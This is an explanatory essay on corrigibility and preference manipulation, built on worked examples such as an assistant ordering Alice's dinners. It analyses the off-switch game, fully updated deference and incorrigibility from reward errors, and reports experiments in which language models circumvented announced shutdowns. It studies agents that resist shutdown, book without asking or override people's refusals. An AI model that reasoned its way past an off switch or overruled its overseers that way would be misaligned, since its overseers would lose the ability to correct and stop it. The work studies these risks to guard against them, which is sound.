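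They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path leads to a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path leads to a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates as if he would stay where he is. It therefore gains nothing by pushing him, and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

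In the same way, Alice's assistant would calculate as though her rating of lentils would stay at 4, and would order stew. But if she came to love lentils on a trip to India, it would order them.

The path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to change people's preferences, but the agent may still change them by accident. The method is therefore safe only if those preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. The researchers tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grew more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the drift continued, because a recommender that predicts people's interests well keeps showing them the same topics. If Alice already liked lentils slightly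 more than stew, her assistant could narrow her tastes just by correctly predicting what she wants every evening.

An agent that ignores changes in people's minds has no reason to seek changes that would raise its score, but it also has no reason to avoid harmful ones. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues find that a recommender serving the reader's initial preferences, or those she would have had anyway, always shows her clickbait. With the scores above, it would count every piece as worth 8, as if she still trusted the site. She would score the first piece 8 and the other nine 1 each, for a total of 17 instead of the 50 she would have given to ordinary articles.

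Designers could respond by treating taste, but not trust, as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues did something like this in their simulation, where the recommender was free to build users' loyalty but not to gain from shifting their interests. The agent then has a reason to keep the reader's trust, but also to win it in any way that works, including ways she would object to.

### What would have happened anyway

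Several of these remedies compare the person with how she would have turned out if the agent had done nothing, but what doing nothing means is often unclear. Without the assistant, Alice might cook for herself, phone the restaurant she already knows, or use a rival app that promotes fried chicken. Each would have left her with different tastes after a year, so the same lentil dinners would count as a large influence by one comparison and a small one by another.

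Researchers have had to choose what counts as doing nothing. The 2022 recommender study used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, but in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation even random recommendations caused some drift. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

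Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural course of a person's preferences. Designers could simulate how the person would develop under a default policy they trust, apply a rule for how such preferences usually drift, or assume her preferences stay as they are. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled, but it needs an accurate model of the person. Experiments on real people can't fully replace that model, because beyond a single step they can't isolate the relevant effects without further assumptions.

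The comparison also needs a starting date. If the penalty compares Alice with how she would have been without the assistant since January, a lentil dinner that she now rates 9 has a penalty of 5. If the comparison instead restarts each evening, the penalty covers only the half point that the previous dinner added, because earlier changes now count as part of her natural tastes. Over thirty evenings, the lentil plan then loses only 5 points in total. It scores 237.5 against 210 for stew, so the assistant orders lentils after all.

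Keeping January as the starting date avoids this, but the estimate becomes less accurate every month. After several years, the assistant would be comparing Alice with a hypothetical Alice who had eaten different meals, perhaps with different people. Carroll and colleagues still find the comparison useful for analysing what an objective rewards. When "doing nothing" is especially hard to define, they advise designers to be more cautious about the system's opportunities to influence people.

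## Why an agent unsure of our preferences lets itself be switched off

Since none of these remedies is sure to work, Alice needs a way to stop the assistant when it goes wrong, such as an off switch. But a capable assistant may be able to disable the switch. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its goal and how sure it is of what Alice wants.

### Fixed goals and the off switch

Suppose the assistant has a fixed goal and scores 8 points for every stew it orders over the next thirty evenings, whatever Alice thinks of them. If nobody interferes, it will score 240. If there is a 10% chance that she will switch it off before tonight's order, its expected score falls to 216. If the effort of disabling the switch lowers its score by one point, it would still score 239, so it disables the switch.

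The assistant can have a reason to resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. It gains by staying on only because it can't order stew when it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that machines with fixed objectives may act in advance to make sure nobody stops them.

Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises. In this version, an agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent chooses consistently and cares only about what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what would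 happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what would happen after a press.

Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. A dog may want to eat something it has found, yet drop it when its owner says so. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. Both objections are sound, but they apply only to an agent that cares what people want. When Alice reaches for the switch, the stew-counting assistant may well infer that she is sick of stew, but this doesn't change its score.

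Experiments on language models don't show that shutdown resistance is inevitable. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models, told to work through a list of maths problems, got around an announced shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven recent models with verifiable requests to stop. The models nearly always stopped, though some carried on and cited unfinished work.

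### The off-switch game

An agent that serves the person's preferences but is unsure what they are has a different incentive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a small assistance game. The agent is considering one action, such as ordering an unfamiliar dish. The action has utility *U* for the person, and the agent being off has utility 0. The agent moves first and has three options.

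| The agent's move | The person's response | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | None | *U* |
| Defer | Allows the action | *U* |
| Defer | Switches the agent off | 0 |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 |

The agent has only a probability distribution over *U*, but the person knows whether *U* is positive or negative. She only has to recognise whether this action is better than doing nothing. She doesn't have to be able to explain why, or write down her preferences in general.

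Let pi(*U*) be the probability that she allows an action with utility *U*. If the agent defers, it expects the average of pi(*U*) × *U*, because a refusal is worth 0. If it doesn't defer, it can act, which is worth the average of *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of these two:

Delta = E[pi(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

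E means the average over the agent's beliefs. The agent should defer when Delta is positive.

### Why deferring to a rational person never does worse

A rational person in this game allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise, so deferring gives the larger of *U* and 0. This is never less than *U* or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0. Delta is therefore never negative.

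We can also see when it is positive. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the cases in which the action would have done harm. Compared with switching itself off, it keeps the cases in which the action does good. Delta is the smaller of the two advantages:

Delta = min(P(*U* < 0) × average loss when *U* < 0, P(*U* > 0) × average gain when *U* > 0)

Both are above zero if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Deferring is then strictly better than its other two moves.

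Suppose the assistant gives a new fish curry a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. Ordering it without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, because she will refuse the curry if she would hate it. The difference, Delta, is 3, which is the average loss her refusal would prevent.

An agent that treated the average of 4 as certain would expect a perfectly rational Alice to say yes, so deferring and ordering would both be worth 4. If it thought there was a 5% chance that she would refuse by mistake, deferring would be worth only 3.8, and it would order without asking. An agent that is certain of *U* is therefore at best indifferent to the switch, and any doubt about the person's judgement gives it a reason to bypass her.

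The uncertain agent lets Alice switch it off because it treats her decision as evidence of what she wants, not because it follows a rule that shutdown is good or that people must be obeyed. If she switches it off, the agent concludes that she would have hated the curry, so it would rather not order it. It has no reason to switch itself off in advance, because it would lose the curries she would have liked. Whether it should do so after her preferences have changed is a separate problem.

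### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the result with an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) calls the assistant Rob and the user Alice, and works through two versions of the example. In the first, Rob thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint. If Rob defers to Alice, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking's utility averages 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, in which case the utility is 0. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

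In the second version, the utility lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40, while deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0, or 40.5. The advantage of deferring quickly disappears as Rob becomes more confident.

| Possible utility of the booking | Chance that she would dislike it | Booking outright | Deferring | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
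| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When the chance that she would dislike the hotel falls by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%, Delta falls by a factor of 16, because Rob now thinks a bad booking is less likely and would be less bad. In this family of examples, Delta is 50 times the square of that chance, as long as the chance is no more than half.

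So the theorem holds even for a very confident agent, but it then guarantees very little. If a question lowered Alice's utility by 1, Rob should still ask in the first version but not in the others. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the result holds only if getting feedback doesn't lower utility, and shows that it can also fail when the agent knows something the person doesn't.

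### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct for the evidence it uses.

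Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, gives the proof step by step. An agent can choose now, or make a free observation and then choose. If it observes first, it picks the best action for each possible result. Its expected utility is

the sum, over all results, of P(result) × (expected utility of the best action given that result)

If it chooses now, the same action has to serve for every result. Its expected utility is

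the highest value, over all actions, of the sum of P(result) × (expected utility of that action given the result)

An agent that observes first can always ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless the same action is best whatever the result.

In the first hotel example, the observation is Alice's answer. Booking is worth 30 on average if she says yes and −20 if she says no. Rob can book after a yes and do nothing after a no, which is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, as before. If Rob has to choose before she answers, booking is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, also as before.

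The theorem has several forerunners. Torsell points to a neglected one by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued in 1931 that a bettor can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954.

Neth points out that deferring differs from the observation in Good's theorem, because an agent that defers can't choose what to do afterwards. If Rob defers and Alice says no, it can't book the hotel anyway. This makes no difference if Alice is rational, since Rob would want to do whatever she said, but it matters if she can make mistakes.

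### A switch that somebody presses at random

Uncertainty about *U* doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to defer. Suppose the person allows the action with a fixed probability *p*, whatever its utility. Deferring is then worth *p* × E[*U*], which lies between 0 and E[*U*]. The agent can get the larger of those two values without deferring, by switching itself off (worth 0) or by acting (worth E[*U*]).

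If Alice decided about the fish curry by tossing a coin, deferring to her would be worth 2, half the 4 the assistant expects from ordering, so it should order without asking. It would be as unsure as before whether she would like the curry, but it could no longer learn anything from her refusal. She would block good curries as often as bad ones, and the assistant expects more good ones. If it expected more bad ones, it would do better to switch itself off than to defer to the coin toss.

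Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of press to lightning striking the robot. An agent has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the agent is about to do something harmful. If its designers treat the person as an ordinary part of its surroundings, with some fixed chance of pressing the switch, the agent will see her as it sees lightning. To give it a reason to defer, they have to build in the assumption that her decision depends on what is good for her.

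### When the person makes mistakes

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use noisily rational choice, which in this game becomes

pi(*U*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−beta × *U*))

Beta is again the person's reliability. With a beta of 1, she allows an action worth 5 about 99% of the time.

Suppose a dish has one of two utilities for Alice, each equally likely. The agent's best move depends on the dish's average utility and on how reliable she is.

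| Possible utilities | Alice's beta | Order without asking | Defer | Switch itself off | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.29 | 0 | Defer |
| 3 or −1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | Order without asking |
| 1 or −3 | 1 | −1 | 0.29 | 0 | Defer |
| 1 or −3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | Switch itself off |

When Alice is reliable enough, the assistant defers to her whether the dish looks good or bad. Otherwise it follows its own best guess: it orders without asking if the dish looks good, and switches itself off if the dish looks bad, because she might let it go ahead by mistake. For the dishes in this table, the change comes at a beta of about 0.45. If the two possible utilities were 2 and −2, their average would be 0, and the assistant would have no reason of its own to prefer ordering or switching off. It would then defer to anyone who did even slightly better than chance.

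Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for agents whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean mu and standard deviation sigma:

Delta = sigma² × (average slope of pi) − |mu| × (probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess)

The slope of pi is how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as its utility *U* rises. The term before the minus sign is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on *U*, and the term after it is the loss if she overruled the agent at random. If she presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. If she is noisily rational, the slope is beta × pi × (1 − pi), which is small when she chooses carelessly or nearly always gives the same answer. So the agent has more reason to defer when it is less certain, and less reason when the action looks clearly good or bad.

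### The toddler in the car

An agent that always deferred would sometimes be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If the car had a fault, a toddler could hardly recognise it or respond sensibly. They add that the same argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning.

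Suppose the car is 99% sure that driving on is worth 10, but sees a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would make driving on worth −100. Driving on without offering a switch is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. If the toddler would press the switch half the time, fault or no fault, deferring is worth half as much, 4.45. Deferring to an adult who makes the right decision 95% of the time is worth about 9.36. The car should therefore give the adult a switch, even though it is 99% sure that the journey is safe.

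This calculation uses five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average utility if it is good and if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) proved that these five are always enough, even if the agent's beliefs don't follow a bell curve, and whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes. Two comparisons then determine the best move.

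Deferring beats acting at once if the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains she blocks:

P(bad) × P(she stops it if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops it if good) × average gain

Deferring beats self-shutdown if the gains she allows outweigh the losses she allows:

P(good) × P(she allows it if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she allows it if bad) × average loss

In the car, the adult prevents an expected loss of 0.95 (0.01 × 0.95 × 100) and blocks an expected gain of about 0.5 (0.99 × 0.05 × 10). The toddler prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and blocks an expected gain of 4.95.

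### Which mistakes matter

These comparisons show why even rare human mistakes can make a confident agent stop deferring. In the second hotel example, Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she isn't honest with herself. If she is never wrong, deferring is worth 40.5, only half a unit more than booking without asking. If she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. In the first example, where Rob is less confident, it should defer unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

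In the confident case, nearly all the loss comes from mistaken refusals. Each percentage point of mistaken refusals causes a loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 45 = 0.405 units, which is 81 times the loss from each percentage point of mistaken approvals (0.01 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.005 units).

If Alice sometimes makes mistakes, Rob can learn from her refusal without deferring to it. If she is wrong 2% of the time, a refusal still means there is about an 84% chance that she would dislike the hotel. But she would dislike it by only 5 units on average, whereas if she refused by mistake she would lose 45. Booking after a refusal is therefore worth about 2.8 on average, more than doing nothing, so Rob would listen to her answer and then book the hotel even if she refused. Good's theorem still holds, since listening never lowers Rob's expected utility, but an off switch can't control an agent that listens and then ignores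 the answer.

Neth's fixed error rate makes this problem look worse than noisily rational choice does. A person with a beta of 1 would be wrong about the same hotel slightly more often, about 1.4% of the time, yet deferring to her would still be worth 40.48, almost as much as deferring to someone who made no mistakes. Nearly all of her mistakes would come when she hardly cared about the result, and she would almost never refuse a hotel worth 45. The agent's incentive to defer therefore depends less on how often people are wrong than on whether they are wrong about things that matter to them. Noisily rational choice leaves out mistakes that are unrelated to the stakes, such as slips of the finger and misheard words.

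### What the agent has to represent

Wängberg and colleagues treat a fallible person as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and minimises it the rest of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this is unrealistic. This assumption does not distort the calculation above, because with only two options every mistake means picking the worse one. It would be a poor model for an agent that also had to learn from the person's other choices, because mistakes there are seldom the worst possible option.

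Benavoli and colleagues also object that the agent in Wängberg's version learns nothing about the person's preferences. In their own version, the person first reveals some of her preferences, and the agent uses these to estimate her utility function before choosing its move. They reach the same result for a rational person, who always keeps the agent under her supervision. If the person is rational only within the limits of her abilities, they prove that the agent can remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about her utility function. An ordinary neural network fails this condition because it produces just one best estimate of what she wants, as does a reward model that gives each answer a single score.

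Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of making an agent more uncertain. The agent received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences, and the designer could make it trust that signal less than it should. Past a certain point, adding uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to defer but reduced its average value to the customer. The agent was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

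The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Alice's assistant has to propose one dish from a long menu. If it ignores most of what it knows about her, it will usually propose something she doesn't want. She can switch it off every time, which prevents harm but leaves her without dinner.

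## When learning more makes the agent defer less

An agent that is as uncertain as its evidence justifies becomes more certain as it learns, so it has less reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this defeats the plan of using uncertainty to keep an agent under control. Once the agent has "fully updated", or learned all it can from people, it has nothing to gain by deferring to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended this argument against Stuart Russell.

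### The option missing from the off-switch game

Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that considers three utility functions equally likely. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks she is equally likely to want stew, curry or pasta for the next month. It starts with stew, and she reaches for the off switch. The assistant rules out stew and gives curry and pasta a probability of 0.5 each. The right dish is worth 10 to her each evening and the wrong one 0. If she switches the assistant off, she will order the right dish herself, but the trouble of ordering reduces its value to 7.

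| What the assistant could do | Expected utility per dinner |
|---|---|
| Keep ordering stew | 0 |
| Order only curry, or only pasta | 5 |
| Alternate between curry and pasta | 5 |
| Let Alice switch it off and order for herself | 7 |
| Avoid the switch, find out which dish she wants, then order it | Almost 10 |

Without the last row, the assistant should let Alice switch it off, but with that row included, it does better to avoid the switch, watch what she eats for an evening or two, and then take over. It has a reason to avoid the switch now if it can foresee that it will learn her preferences, even if it hasn't learned them yet.

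The original off-switch game ends after one proposal, so the agent can't make another. In a longer game, an agent that learns that one dish is bad can gain by staying on to propose a different one. It helps if Alice can say "not that one" as well as switch the agent off. If she still chooses the switch, the agent can infer that she doesn't want the alternatives either.

Arbital explains why designers can't keep an agent deferring by preventing it from finding out what people want. The assistant defers because it expects Alice, left to herself, to order what she wants, so it can learn what she wants by watching her. If her behaviour revealed nothing, the assistant would have no reason to expect her to choose better than it could. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve has the same effect as a fixed goal, because the agent averages over the remaining possibilities.

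### When the agent is wrong to stay on

In the example, Alice is better off if the assistant stays on, because she gets dinners worth almost 10 instead of 7. Defenders of assistance games have used this point to answer Arbital. They argue that if an agent avoids shutdown because it expects to serve the person better, and it is right, then switching it off would be a mistake by the person's own standards. If it is wrong, the problem is its beliefs, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes.

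But some mistakes don't become rarer as the assistant gets more capable. Suppose Alice reaches for the switch because she has to fast before an operation, and the assistant's hypotheses don't include her wanting no dinner. It concludes that she must want curry or pasta, avoids being switched off and orders one of them. Its reasoning is correct given its starting beliefs, so a more intelligent assistant with those beliefs would make the same mistake.

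Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Even if they had left out the true utility function, the agent might find another that gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, and people would probably still be much better off than if they relied on their own efforts. He also said that staying to observe is itself an action. If staying might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the agent has a reason to ask about that too. If staying is certain to be harmless, he couldn't see the objection to it.

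Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people now know how to write down, the agent's best estimate at that point will be far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that people could safely leave in charge. But that agent still wouldn't let them switch it off, so if the designers had made a small error in the rule, they couldn't fix it.

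According to the post, the main question is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% assumes that the agent's mistake has small consequences. Designers can't infer that the consequences will be small from how complete the goal looks, because an agent may sacrifice the one thing its goal leaves out, as in the earlier example of the post-ranking system. Yudkowsky's prediction covers every rule anyone might propose, but he doesn't prove it. A modern language model would certainly consider that Alice might be fasting, though it could miss something less familiar.

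The argument shows that uncertainty can't replace a learning method that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers had hoped that an agent that accepts correction would spare them from finding such a method. But the argument doesn't show that the method is impossible, or that uncertainty is useless in the meantime. If agents will have a lot left to learn for many years, deference based on uncertainty could be valuable throughout.

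### Obedience and good results

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what people lose if an agent simply follows orders. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step. The agent learns about her preferences from these orders and decides whether to follow each one.

Suppose Alice prefers vegetarian dinners to meat by 1 unit but orders meat by mistake 27% of the time. An obedient assistant brings her the right kind of dinner 73% of the time. An assistant that has learned her preference always brings vegetarian food, so it gives her 0.27 units more per dinner on average than the obedient assistant does, but it follows only 73% of her orders.

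Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The best agent obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the agent can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. In their simulations, the agent obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

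If the model is wrong, these gains can turn into losses. Perhaps Alice's meat orders aren't slips, and she orders meat after going to the gym because she enjoys it more then. An obedient assistant would bring her the right dinner every time, while one whose model left out the gym would overrule her on the days she wanted meat. In the simulations, agents whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Agents whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

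They also propose a trial period, such as the first ten orders, in which the agent always obeys. For each order, the agent works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. A model with enough features can nearly always pass this test. If the agent often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the trial period improved the results of agents with missing features without harming the others. The test would not reveal the gym's influence, though, because a liking for meat explains any single meat order, and the mistake appears only in the pattern of her orders over time.

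### An error that no instruction can correct

The agent may also have a faulty reward function. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. CIRL is the older name for assistance games. The example's numbers are abstract, but an allergy can illustrate them. A peanut curry is worth 2 to Alice if she isn't allergic to peanuts and −50 if she is. A plain dish is worth 1 either way, and switching the assistant off is worth 0. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to be allergic or not. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the assistant count the harm of an allergic reaction as a benefit.

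| | Real utility of the peanut curry | The faulty assistant's score for it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice isn't allergic | 2 | 2 |
| Alice is allergic | −50 | 54 |

The faulty assistant orders the curry whatever Alice says, because both of its scores are higher than 1. If she tells it about her allergy, its score for the curry goes up. If she tells it to switch itself off, it carries on because 54 is higher than 0. She is allergic and has a faulty assistant in 5% of cases, which contributes −50 × 0.05, or −2.5, to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 2 × 0.95, or 1.9. The assistant therefore does more harm than good on average, whatever instructions she gives.

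Suppose instead that the engineers hard-wire the assistant to stop on command. Alice can then ask for the plain dish and switch the assistant off if it starts ordering curry. A working assistant gives her 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty assistant can order in a way the switch doesn't block, such as by phone, it has a reason to order that way.

Rewarding the assistant for being off doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working assistant will prefer to be off. If the reward equals what the assistant expected from carrying on, even a small advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the switch determines whether it lets Alice use it.

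The theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that an off switch is needed most when that assumption fails. The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues might not help. Suppose the software treats "switch off" and "pause for a minute" as the same command, and always pauses. It would predict Alice's commands perfectly during the trial, then keep pausing whenever she wanted it off.

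Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors, and that the agent has no reason to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives deference and a working off switch their own utility functions, so that neither depends on the agent being uncertain. The paper also shows that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, since an agent may accept every correction and still be useless, or do a lot of good and accept none.

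A strong starting belief can make an agent impossible to correct in time, even if its code has no errors. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. The shape the person wants requires her next block to go at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot initially gives her shape a probability of *p*, seeing her place a block at the side raises it to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A starting probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot still considers the other shape more likely and builds it.

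If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does with that block will stop it. The paper's remedy is to have the robot interpret her move as a deliberate message. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have put the block on top, so when she puts it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants the first shape.

### Agents that would rather not ask

I. J. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth argues that AI agents may not meet either condition. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and they may want their assistants to do the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision theory for such preferences, in which an agent sometimes does better to avoid free evidence because the evidence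 might mislead it.

Suppose a new dish is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and her answer about it is right 75% of the time. If the assistant asks her and does what she says, the result is 10 with probability 0.375, 0 with probability 0.5 and −10 with probability 0.125. The average is 2.5, so an ordinary agent asks. A cautious agent might instead start from the worst result and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

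−10 + 10 × 0.875² + 10 × 0.375² = −0.94

Switching itself off is worth 0, so the cautious assistant does that without asking. But if it had already heard her say yes, it would have ordered the dish, because −10 + 20 × 0.75² is 1.25, which is more than 0. In this example its caution is merely unhelpful. If stopping were the risky choice and carrying on were the safe one, as might be the case for a car on a motorway, the same rule would make the agent carry on without asking.

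An agent may also doubt that it will draw the right conclusion from what it hears. Exact Bayesian updating generally takes too much computation, so real agents have to approximate it. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the booking, the limit of about 1.2% on her errors also applies to Rob's. If Rob thinks its chance of doing the opposite of what her answer supports is higher than that, it does better to book without asking. This doubt matters only if Rob has to interpret the answer and act on it. If Alice has a switch that works whatever Rob concludes, only her mistakes matter.

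Neth's other objection is that Alice's answers may mislead Rob, a possibility represented by the error rate in the earlier hotel example. Designers could tell the agent to ignore this possibility, but it would then have a poor model of people and do badly at many tasks.

Neth accepts that an agent shouldn't defer to someone who is probably mistaken, provided the agent has reasonable starting beliefs. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying reasonable starting beliefs may be just as hard. Russell imagines a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. An agent with strange starting beliefs could be so sure people want this that it goes ahead without asking.

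People can also seem unreliable when they have made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has to choose between two options she finds incomparable. She may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes she can rank every option will interpret this as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

### When the agent and the person know different things

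In the original game, a rational person knows everything she needs to judge the agent's proposal. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant helps someone delete files from her computer. Only she knows whether it runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. Another program has written code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following utilities, and not running it has utility 0.

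| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the question. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth an average of −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth an average of 2. This plan is worth 1 overall. The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking, and to ask only about code for version 2.0. She then knows that any code it asks about is for version 2.0, so she can agree only if she has that version. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

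The assistant can defer less when the person knows more, as happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask. When she can see the whole number, the expected utility rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant now runs one of the two kinds of code without asking.

Letting an agent send a limited set of messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the agent sees one common situation or one of two rare ones. It does best by always deferring if it can't send messages. If it can send one of two messages, it can tell the person which rare situation she is in, and act alone in the common one. When each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the agent then defers only 2% of the time. With the paper's payoffs, an agent that always defers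 can do equally well, but raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5 makes deferring less the better choice.

In all these examples, deferring less is also best for the person, as far as the payoffs measure what she wants. Garber and colleagues warn that such payoffs may leave out some of her preferences. The agent could then raise its score at her expense by avoiding the switch. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But a capable agent may observe far more than she has time to read.

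### What drift adds

These models assume that the person's preferences stay the same while the agent learns about them. If her preferences drift, the agent can't keep becoming more certain of them indefinitely.

Suppose a vegetarian dinner is worth 1 to Alice if she currently prefers vegetarian food and −1 if she prefers meat. Going without dinner is worth 0. The assistant thinks she prefers vegetarian food with probability *p*, so ordering it without asking is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the assistant defers and she answers correctly, she accepts with probability *p* and otherwise refuses, so deferring is worth *p*. Deferring is therefore worth 1 − *p* more than ordering without asking.

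The table shows this gain after she has ordered vegetarian food twenty times, with each order multiplying the odds by *e* as before.

| Assumed chance of a switch before each dinner | Belief before the next dinner | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 1% | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If her tastes are fixed, almost any inconvenience of asking outweighs the gain. If there is a 5% chance each day that they switch, the gain never falls below about 0.08, however many vegetarian dinners she orders, because even an assistant that knew for certain what she preferred yesterday could be only 95% sure today.

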